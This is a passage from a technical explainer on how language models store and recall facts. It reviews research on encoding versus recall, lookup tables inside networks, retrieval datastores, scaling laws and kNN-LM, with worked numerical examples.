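These models are also long out of date, though some newer ones still do badly on PopQA. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.2% for a 27-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. But that research model was trained on only 262 billion tokens, and its answers had to match the reference exactly, which is stricter than the original scoring. For leading models, the closest equivalent to PopQA is a newer test that also sorts facts by page views.

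### Facts that models store but cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can answer wrongly either because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but fails to recall it. The capacity argument is about storage, but PopQA measures storage and recall together.

To separate them, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles and wrote several tasks for each. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

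- To test storage, which they call encoding, they show the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words. The model has to complete the sentence or answer a question in its place. It passes if it is right in more than half of its eight attempts at either task.
- To test recall, they ask four questions without the article. Two ask for the club and two ask for the band, each in two wordings. The model has to pass all four.

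The models take the encoding test without written reasoning, so that they cannot work out the answer step by step. They take the recall test both with and without written reasoning. This approach needs no access to a model's weights or training data, so it also works on commercial models.

Across 13 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were among the best, and models at this level had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them, and even with reasoning they missed 11% to 12%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows how this depends on popularity:

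| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that the model both encoded and directly recalled, which is about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen to only 63%, so missing storage explains about 3 of the 24 percentage points between them for this model. Mallen and colleagues were largely wrong, at least for facts in Wikipedia, to expect that larger models would not learn facts far into the long tail at any practical size.

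Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the order was reversed. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they had trouble producing.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as having encoded a fact but all four to count as knowing it. If a model passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even if the article's text gave it no help. The results for one fact are far from independent, so the actual effect is smaller. The 83% for GPT-5 is also hard to explain this way, since it concerns only questions in the article's own order. Another weakness is that the article's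 text may help the model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that are hard to guess, but a paragraph about Manchester bands in the early 1990s still narrows the options.

### What is left of the capacity argument

The bounds are theorems about the minimum memory needed to store a set of facts. Leading models appear to have more than enough memory for the facts in this test, so the capacity argument does not explain most of their errors on such facts.

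Limited capacity remains a good explanation for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall did not improve in the same way. As the models grew, more of their errors involved facts they had encoded but could not recall, and these failures reached 40% of all facts when the models answered without reasoning. Capacity may also limit large models on facts much rarer than anything in Wikipedia, where even the least-viewed page covers something an editor considered notable. Calderon and colleagues did not test such facts.

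If recall is the main problem, retrieval can still help, but for a different reason. A retrieved passage that states the answer saves the model from having to recall it, and a passage that omits the answer may also help. In the encoding test, models given text that left out the answer produced many facts that they did not produce when asked a plain question. A datastore of familiar text could provide the access benefit in this way, so a gain from retrieval on rare facts is not evidence that the weights lacked them.

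Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall facts. It recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This gap suggests that reasoning mostly helps with recall, since it would otherwise help with both kinds of fact. Mallen and colleagues found an early sign of this on PopQA when they tested a method in which the model writes its own background passage before answering. The method barely helped the smaller models but clearly improved GPT-3, although no information came from outside. Reasoning is thus an alternative to retrieval for facts the model has encoded, though it takes more computation. A model that is too small can instead be trained briefly on the neighbours of each test input, so that its weights need to suit only that input.

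### Lookup tables inside the network

If storing facts uses up some of a model's capacity, a model that can look them up should have more capacity for other things. Samuel and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Their models trained with paraphrases were better at grammar and nearby context than models trained without them, but worse at following the wider context.

Cheng and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, built the lookup into the network. They note that an ordinary model uses several layers to identify what a familiar phrase refers to. In one earlier analysis of a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector for "Wales" first represented the country, then the title, and only by the sixth layer Diana herself. Their module, Engram, instead fetches a learned vector for the phrase from a large table.

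At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed number, converts each of these short phrases into a row number in a table. Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length, because two phrases sometimes land on the same row but are unlikely to do so every time. It joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$ and compares it with $h$, the network's current vector for that position:

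$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)^\top\, \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the number of coordinates in $h$, and $W_K$ is a learned matrix. Engram then multiplies the retrieved content by $\alpha$ and, after a small further step, adds it to $h$. If the row doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and the table has little effect.

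The table's rows are weights learned in training, so a model with Engram is still parametric. But the model reads only a few rows per token, however large the table is. Cheng and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics chip, and the model ran at most 2.8% slower.

The baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. To make the second model, the researchers replaced 17 of the baseline's 72 selectable experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The comparison is unusually well controlled because both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion per token, and were trained on the same data in the same order. A third model has a larger table.

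| Test | No table | Table of 5.7 billion | Table of 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

At equal size, the table improved all these scores, but it helped reasoning more than recall, and PopQA hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to the table leaving more layers for harder work, since the network's fifth layer with the table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the baseline. The table also seems to free the network to attend to distant text. After further training on long inputs, it raised accuracy from 84.2% to 97.0% on a test that asks for several facts hidden in a long document.

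The small gain on PopQA makes sense because the lookup uses keys of only two or three tokens. That is enough to recognise "Alexander the Great", but a question about an obscure film's director combines a title and a relation that may be many words apart. The larger table added about two points, though that model also has 12.8 billion more parameters in total.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in a trained model. The model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, and they conclude that the table is its main store of facts. But the baseline, which never had a table, scored only 1.9 points lower on TriviaQA than the intact model, so it must have stored nearly as many of the tested facts in its weights. The switch-off test therefore shows how much a model comes to depend on a table it trained with, while the comparison with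 the baseline better measures what the table adds. Unlike a datastore, a table also can't take in new facts without more training.

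## How much pretraining a datastore replaces

A developer with a large collection of text can train a model on it, put it in a datastore, or do both. Singh and colleagues compared these options by training many small models on one part of a collection and letting them search another. In their tests, a token in the datastore replaced anywhere from a small fraction of a training token to more than a thousand, depending on the test and on how much training the model had already had. Even when a datastore token replaces many training tokens, retrieval may not save computation, because embedding the datastore and reading the retrieved passages can take more computation than the extra training would have.

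### One collection, two uses

The models came in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. Each datastore contained either the model's own training text or held-out text from DCLM. Datastores had up to 20 tokens per model parameter, capped at 20 billion tokens, and each larger one included all the smaller ones. The retriever added five passages to each question.

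The nine tests cover trivia, school science and everyday reasoning. The main score is the perplexity of the correct answer, calculated per character and over the answer alone. It can improve even when a model still gets the question wrong, which was important here because retrieval hardly changed the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. Retrieval did correct some answers. For example, one model dated the election of Australia's first prime minister to 1977 without retrieved passages and to 1901 with them.

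### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size. For models without retrieval, Singh and colleagues used a standard one:

$$P(N,D) = A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + L_0.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, both in billions. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as training continues, and $L_0$ is what remains however large both become. Retrieval from a datastore of $R$ billion tokens subtracts a further term:

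$$L(N,D,R) = P(N,D) - C\,N^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D}{10N}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta R).$$

- $C$ sets the overall size of the gain on a particular test.
- The factor with $\delta$ describes how the gain depends on model size. If $\delta$ is positive, larger models gain less.
- The factor with $\zeta$ does the same for training tokens per parameter, measured relative to 10. If $\zeta$ is positive, models with more training for their size gain less.
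- The logarithm describes the effect of the datastore's size. It is zero for an empty datastore, and $\eta$ controls how soon the gain sets in.

On Natural Questions, the fitted values are $C = 0.0132$, $\delta = 0.604$ and $\zeta = 0.258$. With a datastore of 1 billion tokens, the formula gives these gains:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
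| 100 million | 1 billion | 10 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 | 0.18 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 | 0.10 |

When both models train on 10 tokens per parameter, the 1-billion-parameter model gets about 25% ($10^{-0.604}$) of the gain that the 100-million-parameter model gets. This rises to 45% if both train on the same 1 billion tokens, because the larger model then has fewer training tokens per parameter.

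Both exponents are positive on seven of the nine tests. One exception is CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Its $\delta$ is −0.433, so a model ten times larger gets about 2.7 times the gain. This may be because web pages seldom state everyday facts outright, so a model has to infer the answer from related text, which larger models do better.

The formula had an average error of 6.3% when predicting results for combinations of model size and training length that it had not been fitted to. A simpler version that gives every model the same gain from retrieval had an error of 7.0%, and a version with no retrieval term had an error of 9.2%. Letting the gain vary improved the predictions on all nine tests, but not by much.

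Small datastores gave most of the gain. At one datastore token per parameter, the models had a median of 91% of the largest gain observed. On every test, the fitted $\eta$ was one million, the highest value allowed, so the experiments don't show how small a datastore can be before it stops helping. Taken literally, the formula implies that a datastore of 1 million tokens, roughly ten novels, gives half the benefit of one with 1 billion. Ten novels would contain the answers to few trivia questions. If such small datastores do help, part of the gain probably comes from any loosely related text in the prompt, and a control with random passages would show how much.

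### Access benefit and novelty premium

In models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from text the model had trained on gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving held-out text. For example, suppose familiar text lowers perplexity from 3.0 to 2.6 and held-out text lowers it to 2.5. The access benefit, which is the gain from familiar text, is 0.4, or 80% of the total. The novelty premium, which is the extra gain from held-out text, is 0.1.

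This split works because the two kinds of datastore differ only in whether the model trained on the text. Both supply five passages of similar length from the same collection, so they add the same amount of computation. That computation cancels out of the novelty premium but remains part of the access benefit, which compares five passages with none.

The novelty premium was largest in models with little training and approached zero as training continued. This is probably because the same facts appear on many web pages, so a large enough training set already contains most common facts, even if a particular page is new. The premium would be much larger for facts published after training, as in the tests of search agents on recent events.

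### More probable answers and more correct answers

Singh and colleagues also fitted the law to the share of wrong answers on the six multiple-choice tests. Both exponents were negative on all six, so larger and better-trained models gained more from retrieval. For perplexity, the opposite was true on five of the six.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain how such scores can diverge. A multiple-choice score starts with the probability of each option. Dividing by the total for all options gives each one's share, and the model's answer is the option with the largest share. Perplexity depends only on the correct option, whereas the share and the final choice also depend on the wrong ones. These invented numbers show the effect for questions with two options:

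| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of wrong option | Correct option's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no retrieval | 0.001 | 0.004 | 20% |
| Small, with retrieval | 0.004 | 0.012 | 25% |
| Large, no retrieval | 0.10 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Large, with retrieval | 0.12 | 0.09 | 57% |

Retrieval makes the correct answer four times as likely in the small model, which reduces the loss on that answer by 2 bits. But the retrieved passage is about the right subject and also makes the wrong option more likely, so the model still answers incorrectly. In the large model, retrieval makes the correct answer only 1.2 times as likely, which reduces the loss by 0.26 bits but is enough to change the model's answer.

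Singh and colleagues found that the reversal appears as soon as the score compares the options, before the model picks one. Schaeffer and colleagues had seen a similar effect in models without retrieval. The log-probability of the correct answer rose closely with training computation for about 90% of the questions in a difficult science set, but the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the options did so for only 40%.

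### Training tokens saved per stored token

To calculate an exchange rate, Singh and colleagues took a model's loss with retrieval, $L_{\text{ret}}$, and used the formula without retrieval to find the number of training tokens $D_{\text{eff}}$ that would have produced the same loss:

$$P(N, D_{\text{eff}}) = L_{\text{ret}}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{D_{\text{eff}} - D}{R}.$$

The result, $\sigma$, is the number of extra training tokens that each datastore token replaces.

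| Test | 1 training token per parameter | 10 per parameter | 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.23 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.38 | 27.8 | 64.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.32 | 6.1 | −10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 678 | 1,217 | 1,951 |

Across all tests and sizes, a stored token began to help more than a training token at about 5 training tokens per parameter. Before that point, training lowers the loss so quickly that it is the better use of text. After it, another billion training tokens lowers the loss only slightly, so matching even a small gain from retrieval would take much more training. This is why the exchange rate on Natural Questions rises while the gain falls.

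The very large values for CommonsenseQA have a similar cause. Suppose retrieval removes 20% of the part of the loss that depends on training data. Matching that by training takes $0.8^{-1/\beta}$ times as many tokens. That is 1.9 times as many on Natural Questions, where $\beta$ is 0.35 in the formula without retrieval, and 13 times as many on CommonsenseQA, where $\beta$ is 0.087. The rate for CommonsenseQA is therefore high mainly because further training barely helps on that test. When the training curve is this flat, small errors in the fit also cause large errors in $\sigma$. The −10.5 for OpenBookQA is probably such an error, since retrieval did reduce perplexity there.

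### Larger datastores and larger models

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested much larger datastores on existing models. They collected 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, code and encyclopedia articles, and put the three best passages in the prompt. The results below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity.

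| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia from 2018 | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| Medical exam questions | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Perplexity on web text | 4.09 | 4.06 | 3.50 |

On both trivia tests, the 7-billion-parameter model with retrieval needed a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens to beat the 13-billion-parameter model without retrieval. On MMLU and the medical questions, the smaller model with retrieval did not beat the larger one.

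Shao and colleagues saw no clear saturation up to 1.4 trillion tokens, which seems to contradict the early plateau in Singh's experiments. The table suggests that much depends on the test. A few billion tokens of Wikipedia supply the entire gain on Natural Questions, whose reference answers come from Wikipedia, but almost none of the gain in perplexity on web text. A larger datastore keeps lowering perplexity partly because it contains more passages that share wording with the test. When Shao and colleagues removed documents that shared more than eight consecutive words with the test, the gain in perplexity shrank but did not disappear, and the score on Natural Questions barely changed.

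In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured how far a larger datastore can make up for a smaller model when both models use retrieval. They divided 264 million web documents into 12 equal parts and tested models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with increasing numbers of parts. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a 4-billion-parameter model with two parts matched or beat an 8-billion-parameter model with one. The smallest model needed 6 to 10 parts to catch up with the next size, 1.7 billion.

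The first part had by far the largest effect. On Natural Questions, it let the models answer 16% to 21% of the questions they had got wrong without retrieval, while the second added only 3% to 4%. More documents helped mainly by making it more likely that some passage contained the answer. The models did not become better at using such passages. If this coverage matters most, a well-chosen small datastore should work almost as well as a huge one. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most web content can be left out without losing coverage. Its filtered datastore improved scores by a relative 10% on MMLU and 19% on mathematics problems.

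Some researchers instead put the extra memory in a separate set of weights. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), small models with this kind of memory match ordinary models with twice as many parameters. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains a 6.9-billion-parameter memory network with the help of nearest-neighbour searches. A 410-million-parameter model combined with this network outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family, with 39% fewer parameters in total.

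### Retrieval as a compute multiplier

Fang and colleagues expressed the value of retrieval in computation instead of tokens. They trained five models, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and let them retrieve from the collection they had trained on. To the MMLU scores without retrieval, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$y = 0.25 + \frac{0.6907}{1+\exp\left(-0.7968\,\log_{10}\dfrac{x}{2.48\times10^{22}}\right)}.$$

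Here $y$ is the share of correct answers and $x$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The curve starts at 0.25, the score for guessing among four options, and levels off at 0.94 because some of the test's answers are wrong. The largest model scored 0.819 with retrieval. According to the curve, a model without retrieval would need $2.11\times10^{24}$ operations to reach that score. The largest model used $7.34\times10^{23}$, so the compute multiplier is 2.88.

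| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Points gained | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 5.28 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 9.2 | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 7.9 | 4.74 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 6.7 | 4.23 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 5.5 | 2.88 |

The average is 4.86, which Fang and colleagues round to a fivefold multiplier, but the trend is downward. The value for the largest model is the least certain because it requires extrapolating the curve beyond any model they trained.

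Most of this gain is an access benefit. Retrieving from a subset about as large as the text used in training worked nearly as well on MMLU as retrieving from the whole collection. Overlap with the test does not explain the gain. Fang and colleagues found 14% of the MMLU questions in their collection, but removing the overlapping documents hardly changed the result. On a set of mathematics problems, 32% of which were in the collection, the gain shrank after this removal but remained substantial.

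The average multiplier was 6.2 for science and mathematics and 2.5 for the humanities, although retrieval should help least with subjects that require reasoning if it only supplies facts. The extra computation on a longer input may also help, which would explain this pattern. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, extra computation without retrieval, in the form of a majority vote over several attempts, raised the MMLU score from 71.6 to 75.3. Retrieval alone raised it to 77.7, and the two together raised it to 81.0. Because the gains nearly add up, retrieval must provide something that repeated attempts do not, although reading a longer input is a different kind of computation from voting.

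### Whether the gain shrinks as models grow

RETRO's gain from retrieval stayed at about 15% as the model grew from 132 million to 7 billion parameters, and Borgeaud and colleagues describe it as constant. But in Singh's experiments, the gain on Natural Questions fell to a quarter of its previous value with every tenfold increase in model size.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, shows that rescaling a score can reverse the answer to whether retrieval helps larger models more, even if the ranking of all systems stays the same. Suppose retrieval lowers the natural-log loss by 0.2 in both a weak and a strong model. This lowers perplexity by 0.54 if the weak model starts at 3, but by only 0.27 if the strong one starts at 1.5. RETRO's constant 15% gain likewise shrinks in absolute terms, from 0.16 to 0.12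 bits per byte. In the MMLU results of Fang and colleagues, the points gained fall by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, but retrieval removes 23% of the errors at every size.

The training schedules also differ. Every RETRO model trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 3,200 tokens per parameter and the largest 60. In Singh's formula, heavy training reduces the benefit of retrieval, which would make RETRO's small models gain less and the trend look flatter. With the exponents for Natural Questions, the formula gives a model 53 times larger 9% of the smaller model's gain at equal tokens per parameter, and 25% at equal training data. The gain in bits per byte for RETRO's largest model was 75% of the gain for its smallest, so the schedule explains only part of the difference. RETRO also learned to use neighbours during training, and its score covers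 whole web pages, including passages it could copy.

The evidence on accuracy is consistent with a gain from retrieval that first rises and then falls as models get stronger. Shao and colleagues found that the Pythia models, which had relatively little training, stayed near chance on MMLU with or without retrieval, even at 12 billion parameters, while the better-trained OLMo models benefited from it. Singh's models, with up to 3 billion parameters, were still in the range where stronger models make better use of a passage. Fang's smallest model already answered nearly half the questions correctly, and models that improve beyond that level leave fewer errors for retrieval to fix.

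### Tokens saved and computation saved

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, while embedding a token for a datastore takes about 2 per parameter of the embedding model. Singh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, so each stored token took 16 billion operations. Training their smallest model, which had 30 million parameters, took only 0.18 billion per token. At the largest scales tested, embedding the datastore took nearly 12 times as much computation as training that model, but only 0.24 times as much as training the 3-billion-parameter one. Shao and colleagues used an embedding model with 177 million parameters. Embedding a token with it takes less than 1% of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on that token, which helps explain why retrieval did so well in their comparisons at equal training computation.

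Those comparisons leave out the computation needed to answer questions. Five passages can fill the 4,096-token input of Singh's models. For the 1-billion-parameter model, embedding a question and processing the passages adds about $1.2\times10^{13}$ operations per question. A million questions add 2% to the computation used in pretraining, and about 50 million would double it.

Suppose a datastore saves this model from training on another 100 billion tokens, which would take $6\times10^{20}$ operations. Embedding 20 billion tokens for the datastore takes $3.2\times10^{20}$, leaving a saving of $2.8\times10^{20}$. The computation for retrieval uses up this saving after about 23 million questions. A popular service would pass that number quickly, while an internal tool at a small company might never reach it. Emadi therefore recommends adding up the computation for development, updates and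 all expected queries, and warns against treating a compute multiplier like Fang's as a saving for the whole system.

The calculation changes if the alternative to a larger datastore is a larger model. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching one part of their datastore takes about 7 million operations per question, while generating an answer from the retrieved text takes 1.7 trillion with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 6 trillion with the 1.7-billion-parameter one. For a system that already uses retrieval, searching more documents therefore adds very little computation per question, though someone still has to embed and store them.

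## Why looking up the model's own training examples helps: kNN-LM

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of retrieval came from text the model had already trained on, but reading that text in the prompt also took extra computation. kNN-LM, a 2019 system, avoids this complication. It lowers perplexity by looking up examples from the model's own training data, without changing the model's input or weights. In one study, a second output layer achieved about half of this gain without any lookup. Researchers can only partly explain the rest.

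### A datastore of next tokens

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model over its training text again. At each position, they saved the vector the model computed from the preceding text (the key) and the token that came next (the value) in a datastore. A training text of 103 million tokens therefore gives 103 million entries.

To predict the next token of a new text $x$, the system computes the same kind of vector, $f(x)$, and finds the $k$ entries with the closest keys. Khandelwal and colleagues used $k = 1{,}024$. The neighbours give a token $y$ the probability

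$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j}},$$

where $d_i$ is the squared distance from $f(x)$ to the key of neighbour $i$, and $v_i$ is its stored next token. Closer neighbours count for more, and neighbours with the same next token add their weights together. The system then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x).$$

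On Wikipedia text, $\lambda = 0.25$ worked best.

Suppose the text so far is "The 1920 Summer Olympics took place in" and the system retrieves three neighbours, with these invented distances:

| Stored context | Next token | Squared distance | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium staged the 1920 Games in | Antwerp | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| The 1924 Summer Olympics took place in | Paris | 1.1 | 0.40 |
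| The athletes of 1920 sailed to | Antwerp | 2.0 | 0.16 |

The neighbours give "Antwerp" a probability of 0.44 + 0.16 = 0.6. If the model alone gives it 0.02, the mixture gives it 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.165, and the loss on that token falls from 5.6 bits to 2.6. "Paris" could still be more probable than "Antwerp". If the model alone gives "Paris" 0.30, the mixture gives it 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.325.

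Mixing also limits the harm from a bad search. If no neighbour has the right token, that token's probability drops to 75% of what the language model alone gave it, which adds $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.42$ bits to the loss. A bad search can never add more than that, but a good one can reduce the loss by many bits. This is how kNN-LM lowered perplexity in the earlier test of text quality even though it made most of the correct tokens less likely.

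### The gain without new data

Retrieval lowered the 247-million-parameter base model's perplexity on WikiText-103, the Wikipedia benchmark, from 18.65 to 16.12. On a collection of books, perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89. Both datastores contained only the model's training text, so the whole gain is an access benefit.

Looking up new text helps much more than looking up the model's own training examples. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and retrieving from a datastore of 3 billion tokens lowered it to 13.73. The same kind of model trained on all 3 billion tokens reached only 15.17 without retrieval.

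Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that looking up training text helps because judging whether two contexts are alike is easier than predicting what follows them. A reader can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" lead to the same next words without knowing any of his titles. In one test sentence, about a singer's first role in an opera by Bizet, the next word was "Carmen". The model gave it a probability of 0.167, and the neighbours retrieved from the training text gave it 0.624. The closest neighbour was about operas that Mahler had brought to a theatre.

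Matching words alone helps much less than the datastore, which lowered perplexity by 1.9. Mixing in an n-gram model, which predicts from exact matches of the last few words, lowered it by only about 0.2. The researchers also trained a copy of the network without dropout, the random switching-off of units that discourages memorisation. This copy learned to predict every token of the training text, but mixing it with the original network lowered perplexity by only 0.1. The network had room for all of its training text, so a lack of capacity does not explain the datastore's gain.

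Copying explains some of the improvement. Another of the paper's examples is a passage about Anzac Day that also appears almost word for word in the training text. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) divided the Wikipedia articles differently, so that the test set had more rare word sequences and overlapped less with the datastore. Retrieval then reduced the perplexity of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) by only 9%, down from 25%.

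### A second output layer

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, begin with a similarity between the datastore and the last layer of an ordinary model. That layer stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, compares the context's vector with each of them, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. kNN-LM does the same with the keys in its datastore, except that a token can have many keys, roughly 5,000 on average in their experiments.

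kNN-LM's lookup and the ordinary output layer also use different vectors. Each transformer layer gathers information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then processes the result with a feed-forward network. The output layer takes the last feed-forward network's output, while kNN-LM's keys are that network's inputs.

To see how much this matters, Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a second output layer. It had one vector per token, and they trained it to predict the next token while the rest of the model stayed frozen. The model had 268 million parameters and a perplexity of 21.75 on WikiText-103. Mixing in other predictions gave these results:

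| Mixed with the model | Using the attention vector | Using the feed-forward vector |
|---|---|---|
| Datastore | 19.10 | 21.10 |
| Second output layer | 20.35 | 20.69 |

Xu and colleagues report that the second output layer, using the attention vector, achieved 55% of the datastore's gain without any retrieval. They conclude that much of the benefit comes from combining predictions based on two different representations of the context.

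That conclusion fits the datastore, whose gain is four times as large with the attention vector, but it fits the second output layer less well. That layer achieved 40% of the datastore's best gain even when it read the same vector as the model's original output layer. Much of the 55% therefore comes from training another output layer on a frozen network, whichever vector it reads.

Giving each token more trained vectors did not help. With nine per token, the second output layer had a perplexity of 20.70, slightly worse than with one. But perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew, and even the last tenth of the entries lowered it noticeably. The individual examples seem to contain something useful that the trained vectors lack.

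### Approximate search and temperature

To search quickly, kNN-LM uses a library called FAISS, which compresses the keys and checks only part of the datastore, so both the neighbours and their distances are approximate. Exact search should do better, but it did worse:

| Neighbours | Distances | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Approximate | 19.17 |
| Approximate | Exact | 19.67 |
| Exact | Exact | 19.74 |

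Xu and colleagues suggest that search errors act as regularisation by stopping the system from fitting its training examples too closely. However, most of the difference in the table comes from the distances, not the choice of neighbours. This difference also depends on the temperature, a number that divides every distance before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the weight more evenly across the neighbours.

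All three results use a temperature of 1, which happens to suit the approximate distances. After the researchers tuned the temperature for each version, exact distances did better than approximate ones with the full datastore. Khandelwal and colleagues had also found exact distances better. Approximate neighbours still had a small advantage over exact ones, so the regularisation effect may be real, but it is much smaller than it appears in the table.

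Neither factor explains why retrieval helps in the first place. Exact search at the default temperature still lowers perplexity from 21.75 to 19.74.

### Explanations that failed

Xu and colleagues tested several other explanations by building a system with the supposed cause but no datastore.

| Explanation | Test | Perplexity after mixing (21.75 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity: the neighbours rule out unlikely tokens | Keep only the model's own top 32 to 1,024 tokens | No improvement |
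| Plain ensembling: any second predictor would help | Add an identical model trained from a different random start | 18.94 |
| Overfitting: the datastore memorises the training text | Add a copy trained until it fits that text almost perfectly | 21.73 |
| Soft labels: a spread of likely tokens is a better target than one correct token | Add a new model trained on the first model's probabilities | No improvement |

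The results for sparsity and overfitting are convincing. A variant of the sparsity test kept the tokens the neighbours suggested but ignored the neighbours' distances. It lowered perplexity by at most 0.5, so the distances matter too.

The evidence against ensembling as the explanation is weaker. Adding a second model lowered perplexity more than adding the datastore did, and kNN-LM probably benefits as an ensemble does, because two predictors make partly different mistakes. But ensembling isn't the whole explanation, because three models and a datastore did considerably better than four models.

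The soft-label test is also narrow, because it only shows that the model's own probabilities don't help as training targets. The neighbours' probabilities might help, and systems that replace the datastore with a network have since used them successfully.

### The softmax bottleneck

Another candidate is the softmax bottleneck, a limit on the predictions that an output layer can express. Suppose the context's vector has only one coordinate, $h$, and the output layer's vectors for three tokens are −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are $-h$, 0 and $h$. Whatever $h$ is, the middle token can't be the single most likely one.

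In general, let the rows of $H$ be the vectors for many contexts, and the rows of $W$ the vectors for the tokens, each with $d$ coordinates. The scores $HW^\top$ form a matrix of rank at most $d$. Turning them into log-probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which raises the rank by at most one:

$$\text{rank}(\log P) \le d + 1.$$

If the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, the output layer cannot reproduce them exactly. A datastore does not have this limit, because a token can have many keys in different places.

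Xu and colleagues thought this might explain kNN-LM's advantage, although their extra trained vectors did not help. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, tested it directly. They froze the model's last layer and, for each test context, searched for an input vector that would make the layer's output match kNN-LM's prediction as closely as possible. If the bottleneck were to blame, the search should have failed. It succeeded:

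| Prediction | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.13 |
| kNN-LM | 16.92 |
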